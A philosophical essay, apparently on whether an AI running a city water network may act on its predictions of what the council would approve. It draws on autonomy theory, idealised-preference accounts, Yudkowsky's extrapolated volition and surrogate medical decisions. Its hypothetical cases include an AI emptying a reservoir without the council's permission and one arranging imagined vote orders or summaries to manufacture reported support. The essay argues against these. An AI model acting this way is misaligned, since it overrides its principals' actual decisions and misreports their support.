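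Anyone who relies on predicted approval therefore has to distinguish whether a person would say yes if asked from whether they would mind not being asked. The colleague's record of lending books is mostly evidence about the first question. The AI's evidence about the council has the same gap. Somebody asked the council before every vote in those ten years, so the votes are little evidence of how it would react if nobody had asked.

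### Whether sovereignty matters in itself

Enoch (2023), in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, credits Daniel Brudney and John Lantos with drawing his distinction first, in a 2011 article on medical ethics that he hadn't known about. He also reports that Mikhail Valdman drew a distinction close to it to argue that the equivalent of sovereignty has no value. Enoch's reply, like the salt example, appeals to intuition. He challenges anyone who agrees with Valdman to watch a clip from the comedy *Curb Your Enthusiasm* and insist that the hostess in it loses no autonomy.

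If having the last word is valuable only because it protects people from others' mistakes about what matters to them, it becomes less valuable as predictions improve. A nearly perfect predictor would then have little reason to ask anyone anything. The example of sex seems to me the best evidence against this view, because overriding a refusal would be no better if the predictions were perfect. In his 2017 article, Enoch leaves open whether one of the two interests is more basic, and he takes up the question in *Autonomy as Non-alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics* (2022).

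Perhaps sovereignty matters for some decisions and not others. In a draft he circulated with the nudging paper, Enoch says that letting someone else choose your retirement plan needn't reduce your autonomy, because all you want is a good plan. He says choosing a romantic partner is different, because it matters that you are the one who chooses. Valve settings are probably more like retirement plans, but that is harder to say about deciding which part of a city should bear a risk of lead poisoning.

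Others doubt that autonomy explains the power of consent, and Enoch mentions such a challenge by Healey without answering it in detail. One alternative is that consent matters because of the relationship between people who treat each other's permission as a limit on what they may do. This fits the borrowed book rather well, because working out the colleague's answer for yourself would damage that relationship even if you got it right.

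Enoch's later work raises another problem for an AI that acts on predicted approval. Suppose he keeps kosher but finds bacon hard to resist, and his cafeteria's owner puts it away from eye level to help him. He can still take it, so he has sovereignty, and leaving it fits his commitments, so he has non-alienation. But a good explanation of why he left it has to mention what the owner did. Enoch compares this to a skilled archer who hits the target by a fluke. He thinks full autonomy requires that a person's life fit their commitments because they had the last word, and the owner's help weakens the connection between the two.

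Suppose that the AI reads the council's commitments correctly and gives the councillors a button that reverses any change. The city's water policy would then fit what they care about, and they could overrule it at any time. But it would fit because the AI had predicted well and they hadn't pressed the button. The council would therefore lose some autonomy even if every prediction were right. This doesn't show that the arrangement would be wrong, since Enoch stresses that autonomy comes in degrees and that other considerations can outweigh it.

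### What the council can still decide

Predicted approval is most useful when the AI can't reach the council, say because a storm has brought down the phone lines. Enoch thinks that sovereignty no longer matters in the same way once a patient is unconscious, and something like this is true of councillors whom nobody can contact. Non-alienation still matters, and a prediction can help the AI choose the option that best fits what the councillors care about. A predicted objection is a reason to leave the reservoir alone. But unlike most unconscious patients, the council may have decided in advance who takes over when nobody can reach it. If it has named a duty engineer, the AI should go to the engineer before it consults its own model.

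Even here, the prediction could be wrong. Brudney doubts the moral value of substituted judgment, in which a surrogate chooses as the patient would have. According to Bioethics Today's *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths*, his central point is that many bedside decisions involve an "irreducible uncertainty", even when people get help in communicating their values. An accurate prediction may also fail to show what people are committed to in the relevant sense. Enoch argues that preferences formed because of injustice are not fully autonomous. If the east side's residents stopped complaining about their water because nobody ever listened, it would be perverse to send them the worst water on the grounds that they wouldn't object.

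In the original example, the councillors can answer the phone but can't understand the plan by six. They can still tell the AI to go ahead, to stop, or to do whatever the chief engineer thinks best, just as a man can decide how much salt to eat without knowing what it does to his arteries. So the AI shouldn't treat them as if they were unconscious, and both interests are at stake. The AI can use its predictions to decide what to explain in the time it has. If it expects the lead pipes to worry them most, it should explain those before the dosing schedule. It can also tell them that it thinks they would approve if they understood, and why, though this may not convince them.

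If the reservoir would last another month, the engineers could check the plan and the councillors could learn enough to judge it. Asking them would then do little more than delay the plan. Premise 2 relies on the decision they would make if they understood, and in this version they can make that decision themselves. The AI might use its prediction to choose which of its many plans to bring to the council, but acting on the prediction would take the final decision away from the council for the sake of convenience.

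Finally, suppose the council hears the summary and votes no. A prediction that it would approve if it understood gives the AI a reason to explain the plan again, and perhaps to point out that the vote conflicts with priorities the council has affirmed many times. The vote may be a lapse. Enoch gives the example of his son taking away a dessert that Enoch, who is on a diet, is about to eat. The son brings Enoch's life closer to his deep commitments, but if Enoch insists on having the dessert, the son violates his sovereignty. The AI would likewise violate the council's sovereignty if it emptied the reservoir, because it could claim to be loyal to the council's priorities but would not have its permission.

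### Standing permission

The best way to repair the argument is to get actual consent earlier, through a standing permission to act on predictions of what someone would approve. Suppose that in January the council resolves that the AI may make any change to the network that it predicts the council would approve if it understood the change. Dworkin's objection no longer applies, because the council has actually agreed to this arrangement.

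Unlike Premise 2 alone, a resolution can also deal with mistaken predictions. If it permits only what the council would in fact approve, an AI that acts on a wrong prediction acts without permission. The council could instead permit whatever the AI predicts, with reasonable care, that it would approve, and so accept the risk of honest mistakes.

The councillors knew nothing about this particular plan in January, but their permission could still be valid. People who agree to let an arbitrator settle a dispute don't know what she will decide, and Enoch mentions this as a case where consent may give someone else the power to create duties. The councillors do need a fair idea of the kind of decision they are handing over and how badly it could turn out. If they were thinking of pump schedules, it is doubtful that they agreed to let the AI put drinking water through a main that has stood idle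 for years.

The AI will meet cases that the resolution doesn't clearly cover. It may work out what the councillors meant, as any agent has to. But if the resolution mentions valves and not chemicals, and the AI includes chemicals because it predicts the councillors would have done so had they thought of it, it is using hypothetical consent to enlarge the permission. The resolution was supposed to make that unnecessary. The line between interpreting a permission and enlarging it isn't always clear, so the resolution should send doubtful cases back to the council. It could also exclude anything the AI can't undo.

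The council also has to be able to withdraw its permission, or it will have permanently given up the right to make the final decision. Telling the AI that permission is withdrawn should be enough. The AI can't object that the council would keep the arrangement if it were calmer or better informed, since that would again replace the council's decision with a prediction.

People sometimes want to restrict their own later choices. Enoch describes leaving chocolate in the department office to keep it out of his own, and he might go further and ask his son to take away desserts however much he protests. If he then protested, his son would have two conflicting instructions, both actually given by his father, and it isn't obvious which he should follow. If the council wants the AI to ignore the council's later refusals, it would have to say so explicitly, because a general permission to act on predictions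 doesn't include that instruction.

The right to withdraw is also of little use if the council finds out too late. Councillors who learn at nine o'clock that the AI emptied the reservoir at six can only prevent the next such plan. If they withdraw permission on the fourth day of a nine-day operation, stopping at once might leave half the valves in a dangerous position, so the permission should also cover how to stop. After an election, the AI will be predicting the approval of some councillors who never agreed to the arrangement. An expiry date would make the new council decide for itself whether to renew it.

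Perhaps the council never passed a resolution, but the supplier delivered the system with predicted approval switched on and nobody noticed. Leaving the setting on would not count as implied consent by Simmons's standard, because nobody knew there was a choice to make.

The supplier would have a better case if it had announced the setting clearly and made it easy to change. The council would be like the employees in Enoch's nudging paper whose employer enrols them in a pension scheme unless they tick a box. They can leave freely, and saving may be what their deeper commitments require. But they are saving largely because someone chose that default, and Enoch thinks that the stronger its effect, the more autonomy they lose. He thinks that whether such a default is wrong depends on what the people involved owe each other, and that many nudges are unobjectionable if they are transparent and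 people have consented to them.

A default that lets the AI act on predicted approval takes more away than the pension default, though, because it affects whether people will be asked about later decisions, not just how much they save. The same concern applies to classifiers that approve an AI agent's actions in the user's place, if the vendor turns them on by default. People tend to keep whatever setting they are given, so the fact that most users left the classifiers on would be weak evidence that they consented.

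The council hasn't agreed to anything, because its permission to act on hypothetical consent would itself be hypothetical. This holds even if, as the supplier might say, most councils would have chosen the setting if they had thought about it.

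## What people would endorse if they understood

Premise 2 depends on what people would agree to "if they understood", and that phrase can cover very different conditions. For example, one of the councillors, Ruth, might have dozed off by the time the clerk calls the vote on the water plan. When the AI predicts what she would say if she were awake, it is predicting the answer she would give with her current opinions, because waking her would not change them.

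Now suppose Ruth is awake and opposes the plan because she believes nobody has touched the idle main since it closed. In fact, contractors relined it last spring, and she would vote yes if she knew that. The Ruth who knows about the relining differs from the real one only in that belief and wants the same things.

Supposing that she knows everything relevant is a much bigger change. She would have to know the hydraulics and the chemistry, but also what nine days of low pressure are like with a newborn baby, and how it feels to learn that your child has been drinking lead. People rarely learn that much without coming to care about different things. We could also suppose that she reasons better, so that she can keep several hundred valve movements in mind and never worries more about a vivid risk than about a likelier dull one. Finally, we could make her wiser, which might mean that she is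 more patient and less vain, and doesn't care about the next election. The AI may be right that Ruth would vote for the plan after all these changes, but she might be so different by then that her own husband wouldn't recognise her.

Idealisation means replacing what people want with what they would want under improved conditions like these. Enoch's doctor case requires very little idealisation, since the patient only has to be awake. The bridge case also requires little, since the man lacks only one fact. The political theories Enoch discusses require much more when they appeal to what citizens would accept if they were rational.

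It is hard to find a principled place to stop correcting people's desires. Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, explains why, starting from the theory that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. If you want a wrench only because you wrongly think it will do the job, getting it does you no good, so we should ignore desires that rest on false beliefs. Cathy would want a cat if she didn't wrongly think she was allergic, so we should also count what people would want without their false beliefs. Dave is lonely and has never thought of getting a cat, which suggests counting what people would want with full information. Someone else may believe his friends when they say opera would enrich his life, but have no wish to go until he has heard some. A man too shy to enjoy being a comedian might love it if he got over his shyness.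 Each correction seems about as reasonable as the one before, but together they lead to an ideal observer who has had every experience and has the right personality.

Noggle then asks which personality is the right one. A belief is correct if it is true, but nothing comparable makes a character trait correct. A philosopher might want a life of meditation if she became more spiritual, or an MBA if she became more worldly. We can't choose between these versions of her unless we already know what is good for her. Likewise, a braver Ruth might approve the water plan and a more cautious Ruth might reject it, so an AI that decides which version is wiser is also choosing her vote for her.

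### Advice from a better-informed self

The philosophers who worked out these conditions most carefully wanted to explain what is good for a person, or what she has reason to do, not when someone else may act for her. So even if one of their theories is true, a prediction based on it is evidence about the council's interests, and treating it as a license would need a further argument.

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), calls a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right times, and sees whether she still has the desire. According to Peter Railton, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he knew his present situation fully and vividly and made no mistakes in reasoning. The double "want" matters because a fully informed Ruth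 has no use for a briefing on the water plan, but she would want the real Ruth to have one.

Michael Smith gives a similar account of reasons for action in *The Moral Problem* (1994). What you have reason to do depends on what a fully rational version of you would want you to do in your actual situation. Being fully rational includes having desires that fit together well, and Smith expects that all fully rational people would end up agreeing on what to do. If he is right, it hardly matters whose approval the AI predicts. Any other town's councillors would give the same answer if they were fully rational, so the AI would not need ten years of minutes to predict it.

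Rosati (1995) calls theories like Brandt's and Railton's "Ideal Advisor" accounts. She notes that they seem to provide a standard for comparing very different lives, even if we can't use it when making choices. Another attraction, according to Loeb (1995) in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, is that they connect your good to what motivates you. Without that connection, it would be unclear why you should take an interest in your good. This is close to Enoch's concern with non-alienation. But the connection weakens as the adviser becomes less like you. Noggle quotes the philosopher Mark Johnston, who says that one may reasonably answer "So what?" on hearing how an ideal observer's evaluation differs from one's own.

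The critics also doubt that any one person could hold all the information. In a 1994 article, David Sobel considers two ways someone might acquire it, which the writer Gwern Branwen summarises in *Against utilitarianism*. Suppose she has to compare life in a village with life in a city. She might live one life after the other and remember both. But if she lives in the city first, she can't find out what the village is like for someone who has never known anything else. Alternatively, she might forget each life before starting the next and recover all her memories at the end. Her verdicts at different times may then conflict, and we need some way of deciding which counts.

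Branwen replies that Sobel asks for too much by requiring the informed self never to make a mistake. People make rough comparisons between lives all the time, and a powerful enough agent might do it much better. A commenter on the summary adds that it is easy to rank a day spent with a good book above a day spent being beaten up by baboons. This is a good reply for showing that some comparisons have answers, but it helps less with the water plan. The councillors have to weigh a small risk of poisoning against a larger risk of shortage, and small differences in how someone becomes informed can change the answer.

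One such difference is how she pictures the facts. In *Brandt's Definition of Good*, Velleman (1988) argues against Brandt that people can represent the same fact in different ways, which may move them differently. A percentage and a photograph of a sick child may both convey the risk of lead accurately. Telling Ruth to imagine the risk as vividly as possible doesn't settle which one she should look at.

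Loeb raises a different problem about which facts to include. Brandt counts only available information, by which he means roughly what the science of the person's day accepts and what public evidence supports. Suppose chemists discover next year that one of the chemicals in the plan damages people's kidneys. If only this year's science counts, we would have to say that the dosing was good for the residents until the discovery. If we include facts that nobody knows yet, the AI can't predict what a fully informed Ruth would say, because it doesn't know them either. If the old pipes are going to release lead, she would know this and vote no, but the AI can at most predict what she would say if she believed what it believes.

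The informed self may also care about different things. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations these theories remove help shape how we value things. Sobel suggests that a fully informed self might find us so pathetic that it wished us dead. Branwen thinks this treats an ideal judge too much like a moody human being. But milder versions of the problem are familiar. If Ruth spent years studying hydraulics, she might come to care about the network the way engineers do, and the AI would then be predicting an engineer's approval.

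L. A. Paul discusses changes of this kind in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She argues that before you have a child, you can't know what having one will be like, and that having one may change what you most want. You can't decide by consulting the parent you would become, because that parent has preferences you don't have and might never acquire. Paul suggests people sometimes have to choose whether to discover who they will become.

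### Which fact comes first

The order in which someone learns things can also change what she ends up wanting. Suppose Ruth doesn't yet know two facts about the water plan. It would cut the chance of a serious shortage from 30 per cent to 5 per cent, and it would add a 2 per cent chance of unsafe lead levels on the east side. If she weighs probabilities by how bad the outcomes are, she should approve as long as she thinks a lead incident is less than 12.5 times as bad as a shortage, since the plan cuts the risk of a shortage by 25 percentage points and raises the risk of a lead incident by 2.

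Suppose Ruth learns about the shortage first, from a dialysis clinic that had to send patients away during the last one. She takes up the patients' cause. When she later hears about the lead, she thinks it would be ten times as bad as a shortage, so she approves the plan. If she instead visits the east side first and meets the parents of a child with lead poisoning, she takes up their cause. She later hears everything the clinic has to say, but she still thinks lead would be twenty times as bad as a shortage, and she votes no. By the end, she knows the same facts and gives the same odds in both cases.

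The order of the visits can affect Ruth even if she reasons well. If it had changed her beliefs, that would suggest a mistake, because someone who updates probabilities by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for learning from evidence, reaches the same probabilities whichever piece of evidence comes first. But the theorem doesn't determine how many shortages are as bad as one case of contaminated water. We could average her two figures and get fifteen, which makes her refuse, but it is hard to see what in her own outlook makes the average the right answer. Because the AI writes the summary, it chooses which fact she would read first.

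Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* gives indeterminacy of this sort as one reason to doubt that you should value whatever an idealised version of you would value. Carlsmith, who had been inclined to accept that view, also finds it too passive, because people partly make themselves who they are by deciding what to care about. If Ruth hasn't yet decided how much worse lead is than a shortage, there may be nothing for the AI to find out until she does.

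### Why improve the imagined person?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), Enoch asks what entitles a theorist to prefer the improved person's answer. He compares people's responses to a watch, in a passage that *Against utilitarianism* reproduces. If you want to know the time, you have reason to make sure your watch has a charged battery, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. But if the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be right, and you would no longer have that reason to change the battery. So we have a natural reason to idealise a response when it tracks something independent of it. Someone who thinks our responses make things good can't give this reason.

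This is a problem for Premise 2. If the councillors' approval is only evidence of the plan's merits, as an ordinary watch is only evidence of the time, then it makes sense to ask what they would say if they understood more, but the redundancy objection applies. If their approval is supposed to make the plan permissible, it isn't clear why the approval of councillors who understood more should do this better than the answer the real ones would give at five o'clock.

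Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, defends idealising on behalf of theories that tie a person's good to her attitudes. A woman may badly want to marry her high school sweetheart without realising that they are incompatible, and someone who would love pineapple may not want it because he has never tasted it. Sobel replies to Enoch, roughly, that we want to know a person's attitude to the option as it really is, and that someone who misunderstands the option has an attitude to something else until she is informed. The reply works well for Ruth's false belief about the main, since she opposes a plan to send water through a filthy pipe, which nobody has proposed. It doesn't justify making her braver or less vain, because her vanity doesn't cause her to mistake one plan for another.

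### Preference purification

Some behavioural economists have tried something similar with ordinary consumers. When people's choices violate standard assumptions about rationality, these economists treat the choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what each person would have preferred without the mistakes. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) criticises this practice.

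In one experiment, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others first received a mug and then said whether they would sell it back for each of the same sums. Both groups would leave with either a mug or the money, but the median value was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. Losing something feels worse than failing to gain it, which can explain the difference but seems a poor reason for one price to be more than double the other. Even so, it doesn't follow that the sellers asked too much, because the choosers may have valued the mug too little.

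In another study, workers picked free snacks for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, they were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were hungrier. When they chose shouldn't much affect what they would want a week later, but this doesn't settle whether they really prefer an apple or a Mars bar.

According to Infante and colleagues, purifying such choices assumes that each of us contains a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Economists describe the shell in detail, including how hunger directs attention, but they assume the agent inside is rational and say almost nothing about how it would think. Even a rational agent would need some basis for choosing a particular price for the mug. If there is no such agent, removing the effects of psychology may leave no preference to recover.

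The same difficulty arises if the councillors approve more plans when meetings run late. To correct for this before predicting what they would say about the reservoir, an AI would have to decide whether they are too lenient when tired or too strict when fresh, and the voting records don't show which.

Some mistakes are easier to identify. In some energy markets, competing suppliers sell the same product under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. We can reasonably call this a mistake because we can rank the suppliers by price without knowing anything about the customers' psychology. In Enoch's terms, we can check the watch against the time, which we can't do with the mug.

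Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, argues that preference purification doesn't need an inner agent. He says it can be explained by structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together rather than how she forms them. This may answer the complaint about an invented agent, but the AI would still have to predict how a person would resolve an inconsistency. A student would be consistent if he valued the mug at $3.12, $5 or $7.12 in both experiments. Consistency gives him a reason to change something, but the AI can't infer from that alone which change he would make.

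### Three plans and no winner

Even if each councillor had a definite informed preference, the council might not have one. Suppose it has delegated the decision to three members, Omar, Elena and Jack, who fully understand three ways of dealing with the drought: using the reservoir, rationing water, or bringing it in by tanker. Their rankings are as follows.

| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
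|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | Reservoir | Rationing | Tankers |
| Elena | Rationing | Tankers | Reservoir |
| Jack | Tankers | Reservoir | Rationing |

Omar and Jack prefer the reservoir to rationing. Omar and Elena prefer rationing to tankers, and Elena and Jack prefer tankers to the reservoir. So whichever plan is chosen, a majority prefers another. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century, and they can occur even when no one is confused or badly informed.

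All three might still vote for the reservoir over doing nothing. But they might also vote for rationing or tankers over doing nothing, so this wouldn't show that the committee favours the AI's plan. If the members vote on two plans and then put the winner against the third, the plan left until last always wins. An AI that wants to report support for the reservoir can imagine a vote between rationing and tankers, followed by one between rationing and the reservoir. It could predict every member's vote correctly and still have chosen the result. A real committee has the same cycle, but it also has a chair and rules of procedure that the council actually adopted.

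### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes programming a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The AI would then act where people's wishes agree.

Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A wouldn't help him. In a harder case, Fred wants to kill Steve and says this is to protect other people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. If he became more like the person he hopes to be, he would be horrified that he had wanted Steve dead. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of what Fred wants in the relevant sense.

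Yudkowsky measures how far such an extrapolation has gone by how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today. Fred would readily agree about the diamond, so the distance is short. At medium distance, the result would seem obvious to Fred only after a long education, and at long distance he would find it incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks that people who help a friend should stop at the short distance, and that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept that. He thinks different precautions apply to a very powerful AI, because he doesn't see much difference between shooting Fred and granting Fred a wish that will kill him.

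When people's wishes diverge, Yudkowsky would also have the AI consider how strong and clear each wish is, so a weak and confused preference of 60 per cent of humanity might yield to a strong and clear one held by 10 per cent. The AI should need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about, especially if the wish comes from selves very distant from the present ones. He imagines that our remote descendants might value cheesecake enormously for reasons we can't grasp. That would be a reason to stop anyone destroying the world's cheesecakes, but not to fill people's lives with them. Where the AI can't predict what people would want, it should leave options open, and if the predictions are too chaotic, it should call a programmer or shut down safely.

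Counting the strength of people's wishes could break the cycle among Omar, Elena and Jack, for example if Jack cared far more than the others. But the AI would need a way to compare the strength of different people's wishes, and the cycle would remain if all three cared equally. The rule about prevention is more useful because a predicted objection could stop the AI from emptying the reservoir much more easily than a predicted approval could allow it. This agrees with what Enoch's example of the two unconscious patients suggested about hypothetical refusals.

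But Yudkowsky had doubts about these rules almost at once. In a passage added before publication, he calls the essay "already obsolete" and says that he might abandon the whole idea in 2005. He had come to worry that requiring so much agreement would make it too hard to improve on the programmers' first design, so he moved the agreement rules out of the basic design and into a list of features that people's extrapolated wishes might or might not select. That removed the proposal's main restraint on the AI. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he went further and wrote that an AI built to carry out humanity's extrapolated wishes is out of reach for a first attempt.

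Under the proposal, the system would replace itself or shut down if people's extrapolated wishes were that no AI should act on those wishes. But the programmers choose how to extrapolate them, and a living person's objection would count only if a wiser version of himself agreed with it. This is close to what Isaiah Berlin warned about when he described rulers who claim to act for people's "real" selves.

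### Smaller corrections

Defenders of Premise 2 could accept most of these objections and have the AI correct only specific errors, such as Ruth's belief about the main. Noggle discusses a way to do this without imagining a different person, by appealing to a more general desire that the real person already has. Dave has never wanted a cat, but he wants company, which a cat would provide. Similarly, Ruth wants clean water for the east side, and her objection to the main depends on a mistake about what would come out of it.

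The AI can identify such errors fairly reliably, and they tend to be the easiest for it to correct by speaking to the person. It could tell Ruth in one sentence that contractors have relined the main, and she could then vote. Acting on her corrected preference without telling her makes sense if the AI can't reach her, as at the bridge. In the original water plan, however, the councillors lack years of training in hydraulics, which no single correction would give them.

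A second way of asking for less is to act only where every reasonable idealisation agrees. The AI would predict what Ruth would say with the clinic first and with the east side first, with statistics and with photographs, and with more courage and with more caution, and rely on her approval only if she approved in every case. This is a sensible way to test a prediction, because it would have exposed the problem with the two visits and would stop the AI from picking whichever version of Ruth gives a convenient answer.

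Somebody still has to decide which idealisations are reasonable, and an AI could obtain agreement by leaving out the versions of Ruth that say no. If it includes a wide range of versions, they will probably agree that nobody should poison the water but may not agree on any plan for the drought. The rule would then leave the reservoir untouched, even if most versions of her thought that was the worst choice. The real councillors can disagree just as much and still settle the question by voting before six.

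## Deciding for patients who cannot decide

Doctors and relatives often have to choose for someone else without a settled theory of what people would want under better conditions. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, report that when an important treatment decision comes up, a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to make it. Courts have allowed hospitals to act on something like predicted approval for decades, and people who want an AI to do the same can cite this precedent. But judges and legislators attached conditions to the practice, and an AI's principals meet few of them.

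### The usual order

Leonard has had a severe stroke and now has pneumonia, and he will probably die unless doctors put him on a ventilator. If he wrote an advance directive while he was well, with instructions for a case like this, the doctors should follow it. If he didn't, his daughter may become his surrogate. She should then use substituted judgment, which means choosing what Leonard would have chosen, and she can draw on how he lived and what he said after visiting his brother in intensive care. If nobody knows what he cared about, or if he was never able to form a view on such things, she should use the best interests standard, which means choosing what would benefit him most, going by what a reasonable person would want in his situation.

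Funer and Hempeler describe this order as widely accepted. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) report that most US states instruct surrogates to use substituted judgment. In *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025) point out that preferences also matter under the best interests standard, because getting what one prefers is evidence of well-being and may be part of it. So Leonard's daughter might cite his remark about his brother under either standard, to show what he would have chosen or what would be bad for him.

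*Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) separates two claims that substituted judgment combines. The first is about what Leonard would decide in his present circumstances if he had capacity. The second is that his daughter ought to decide the same way. In the argument about the water plan, Premise 3 corresponds to the first claim and Premise 2 to the second. Surrogates get the prediction wrong in about a third of cases, but even a daughter who was never wrong would need a reason to let her father's hypothetical choice settle the matter. The usual reason is that following it respects him as someone who used to run his own life.

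A directive comes first partly because Leonard's considered instructions are better evidence of what he wants than his daughter's guess. Funer and Hempeler also give a reason unrelated to accuracy, which they take from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. When Leonard signs a directive refusing a ventilator, he makes a decision, and his daughter only has to see that the doctors carry it out. A diary entry saying that he dreads ventilators would only give her evidence. Similarly, a council resolution about the idle main would be a decision, while the council's ten years of minutes are only evidence.

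Courts don't always distinguish the two. Under the Massachusetts case *Matter of Guardianship of Roe* (1981), a preference someone expressed while presumably competent carries great weight. A judge may still set it aside on finding that the person lacked capacity at the time, or that on reflection he would not stick to it in his changed circumstances. The second exception treats his stated preference as evidence of a hypothetical choice, and better evidence can outweigh it. English law is firmer about refusals. In the UK Supreme Court's *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James* (2013), Lady Hale explains that doctors may not lawfully give a treatment that the patient has refused in a valid and applicable advance decision. Patients have no power to demand treatment, in advance or at the time.

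Suppose the council had passed a resolution last January banning any use of the idle main. Under the English approach, the AI would have to leave it alone. Even under the Massachusetts approach, a judge, not the party seeking to open the valves, would have to decide whether the councillors would have changed their minds.

### What Karen Quinlan would have said

One night in April 1975, twenty-one-year-old Karen Ann Quinlan stopped breathing for at least two fifteen-minute periods. She survived with severe brain damage, unaware of her surroundings and dependent on a respirator, and her father asked the New Jersey courts for permission to have it disconnected. In *In Re Quinlan* (1976), the state's Supreme Court imagined her "miraculously lucid for an interval", aware of her condition and about to return to it. The judges had no doubt that she could then have chosen to end the treatment.

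This idealises her very little, since she only has to wake up and learn her condition. But it shows only that she had a right to stop the treatment, not that she would have used it. The court found her friends' testimony about conversations with her too weak to establish what she would have chosen. It still allowed her guardian and family to give their best judgment, because otherwise she would lose the right by being unable to exercise it. It added that the overwhelming majority of people would choose the same way for themselves or for those closest to them.

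The court accepted that nobody had shown what she would have wanted, and it let her father decide anyway. Its ruling depends less on a prediction of her wishes than on a view about who should make that prediction. According to the Center for Practical Bioethics' *Case Study*, the order also required her physicians to consult the hospital's ethics committee if they concluded that she had no reasonable possibility of recovering awareness. If the committee agreed with their prognosis, they could withdraw the respirator without civil or criminal liability. The judges hoped that a committee would catch cases in which a family or a doctor had unworthy motives.

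### A man with no earlier will

Joseph Saikewicz had never been able to make his own medical decisions. He was sixty-seven, with a mental age of under three, and had lived in state institutions in Massachusetts since 1923. He made his wishes known by gestures and grunts. In April 1976 doctors found that he had a form of leukaemia that is always fatal. Chemotherapy offered him a 30 to 40 per cent chance of remission, probably for between two and thirteen months, but it would make him very ill first. Without it he would die within weeks or months, probably without pain. Most people who can decide for themselves in this situation choose chemotherapy. The local judge ordered the doctors not to give it, and Saikewicz died that September.

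The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz* (1977) explains why that was right. The court said that what most patients choose doesn't settle what Saikewicz would choose, because those patients know why they are in pain and can hope to benefit from it. A fair comparison would require asking people whether they would accept something painful and unfamiliar, in a strange place and perhaps under restraint, for advantages they could never understand. The court wanted the decision Saikewicz would have made if he were competent, taking into account that he was not and never would be.

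The hypothetical Saikewicz who makes this choice is hard to picture. He understands chemotherapy well enough to weigh it, yet must take into account that, as the actual patient, he won't understand it. He resembles the adviser in Railton's theory, who knows everything and says what he would want for his actual, ignorant self. Karen Quinlan had at least held opinions, even if nobody could prove what they were. Saikewicz had no such past, and the judges relied instead on how frightened and confused the treatment would make him. Those are good reasons to withhold it, but they don't depend on what he would hypothetically have chosen.

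New York's highest court refused to follow this approach. According to the survey of earlier cases in the US Supreme Court's *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Dep't of Health* (1990), the court thought it unrealistic to ask what John Storar, a man of fifty-two with a profound intellectual disability and bladder cancer, would want if he were competent. It required doctors to continue his blood transfusions. The two courts disagreed about method, but the difference between the treatments could easily explain the different outcomes, because the transfusions didn't cause excessive pain and chemotherapy would have.

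Saikewicz's inability to understand treatment counted against treating him. An AI that cites the council's inability to understand the plan as a reason to go ahead draws the opposite conclusion from the same kind of fact. A resident who wakes to low pressure and brown water, and gets no explanation that makes sense to her, also bears a burden that someone who understood the plan would not.

The history of substituted judgment gives another reason for caution. The Massachusetts court traces it to an English case of 1816, in which a judge authorised a gift from an incapacitated man's estate to someone he had no duty to support, reasoning that he would have made the gift himself. In 1969 a Kentucky court allowed surgeons to take a kidney from an incompetent man for a transplant. It reasoned that he would benefit too, given his relationship with the recipient, so it could presume he would agree.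 Perhaps he would have agreed, but in both cases the court used a prediction about a man who couldn't object to give something of his to someone else. A plan that sends the worst water to the east side does something similar.

Children raise a related problem, because nobody can yet consult the adults they will become. Wilkinson and colleagues discuss Hannah, a twelve-year-old with heart failure who refuses a transplant. The girl on whom they base the case later accepted one, and at eighteen she was glad to have changed her mind. They argue that even if a doctor could have predicted this while she was still refusing, the prediction could not support substituted judgment in the sense that applies to adults, though it might help in judging her best interests. The council that understands hydraulics is more like the adult Hannah than like Karen Quinlan before her collapse. That council has never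 existed, so the AI can't claim to be continuing decisions the council used to make.

### How sure a surrogate must be

Nancy Cruzan's car overturned in Missouri in January 1983, and her brain went without oxygen for an estimated twelve to fourteen minutes. She never regained awareness, and her parents asked the hospital to stop feeding her through a tube. The main evidence of her wishes was a "somewhat serious" conversation with a housemate about a year before the accident. She had said that if sick or injured, she would not want to go on living unless she could live at least halfway normally. The trial court thought this was enough, but Missouri's Supreme Court called it unreliable.

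A majority of the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution allows a state to demand clear and convincing evidence in such cases, a higher standard than the balance of probabilities used in most civil disputes. It reasoned that wrongly stopping her feeding would be irreversible, whereas wrongly keeping her alive would leave time for better evidence of her wishes to emerge or for medicine to advance. The court also held that a state need not accept the substituted judgment of close relatives without substantial proof that it reflects the patient's own views. It didn't doubt that the Cruzans loved their daughter, but it said that people in their position are not entirely disinterested.

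The judges decided what Missouri was allowed to require, and other states can require less. Despite Missouri's high standard, the state's courts later accepted new evidence and granted the request of Nancy Cruzan's parents, according to EBSCO's *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health*.

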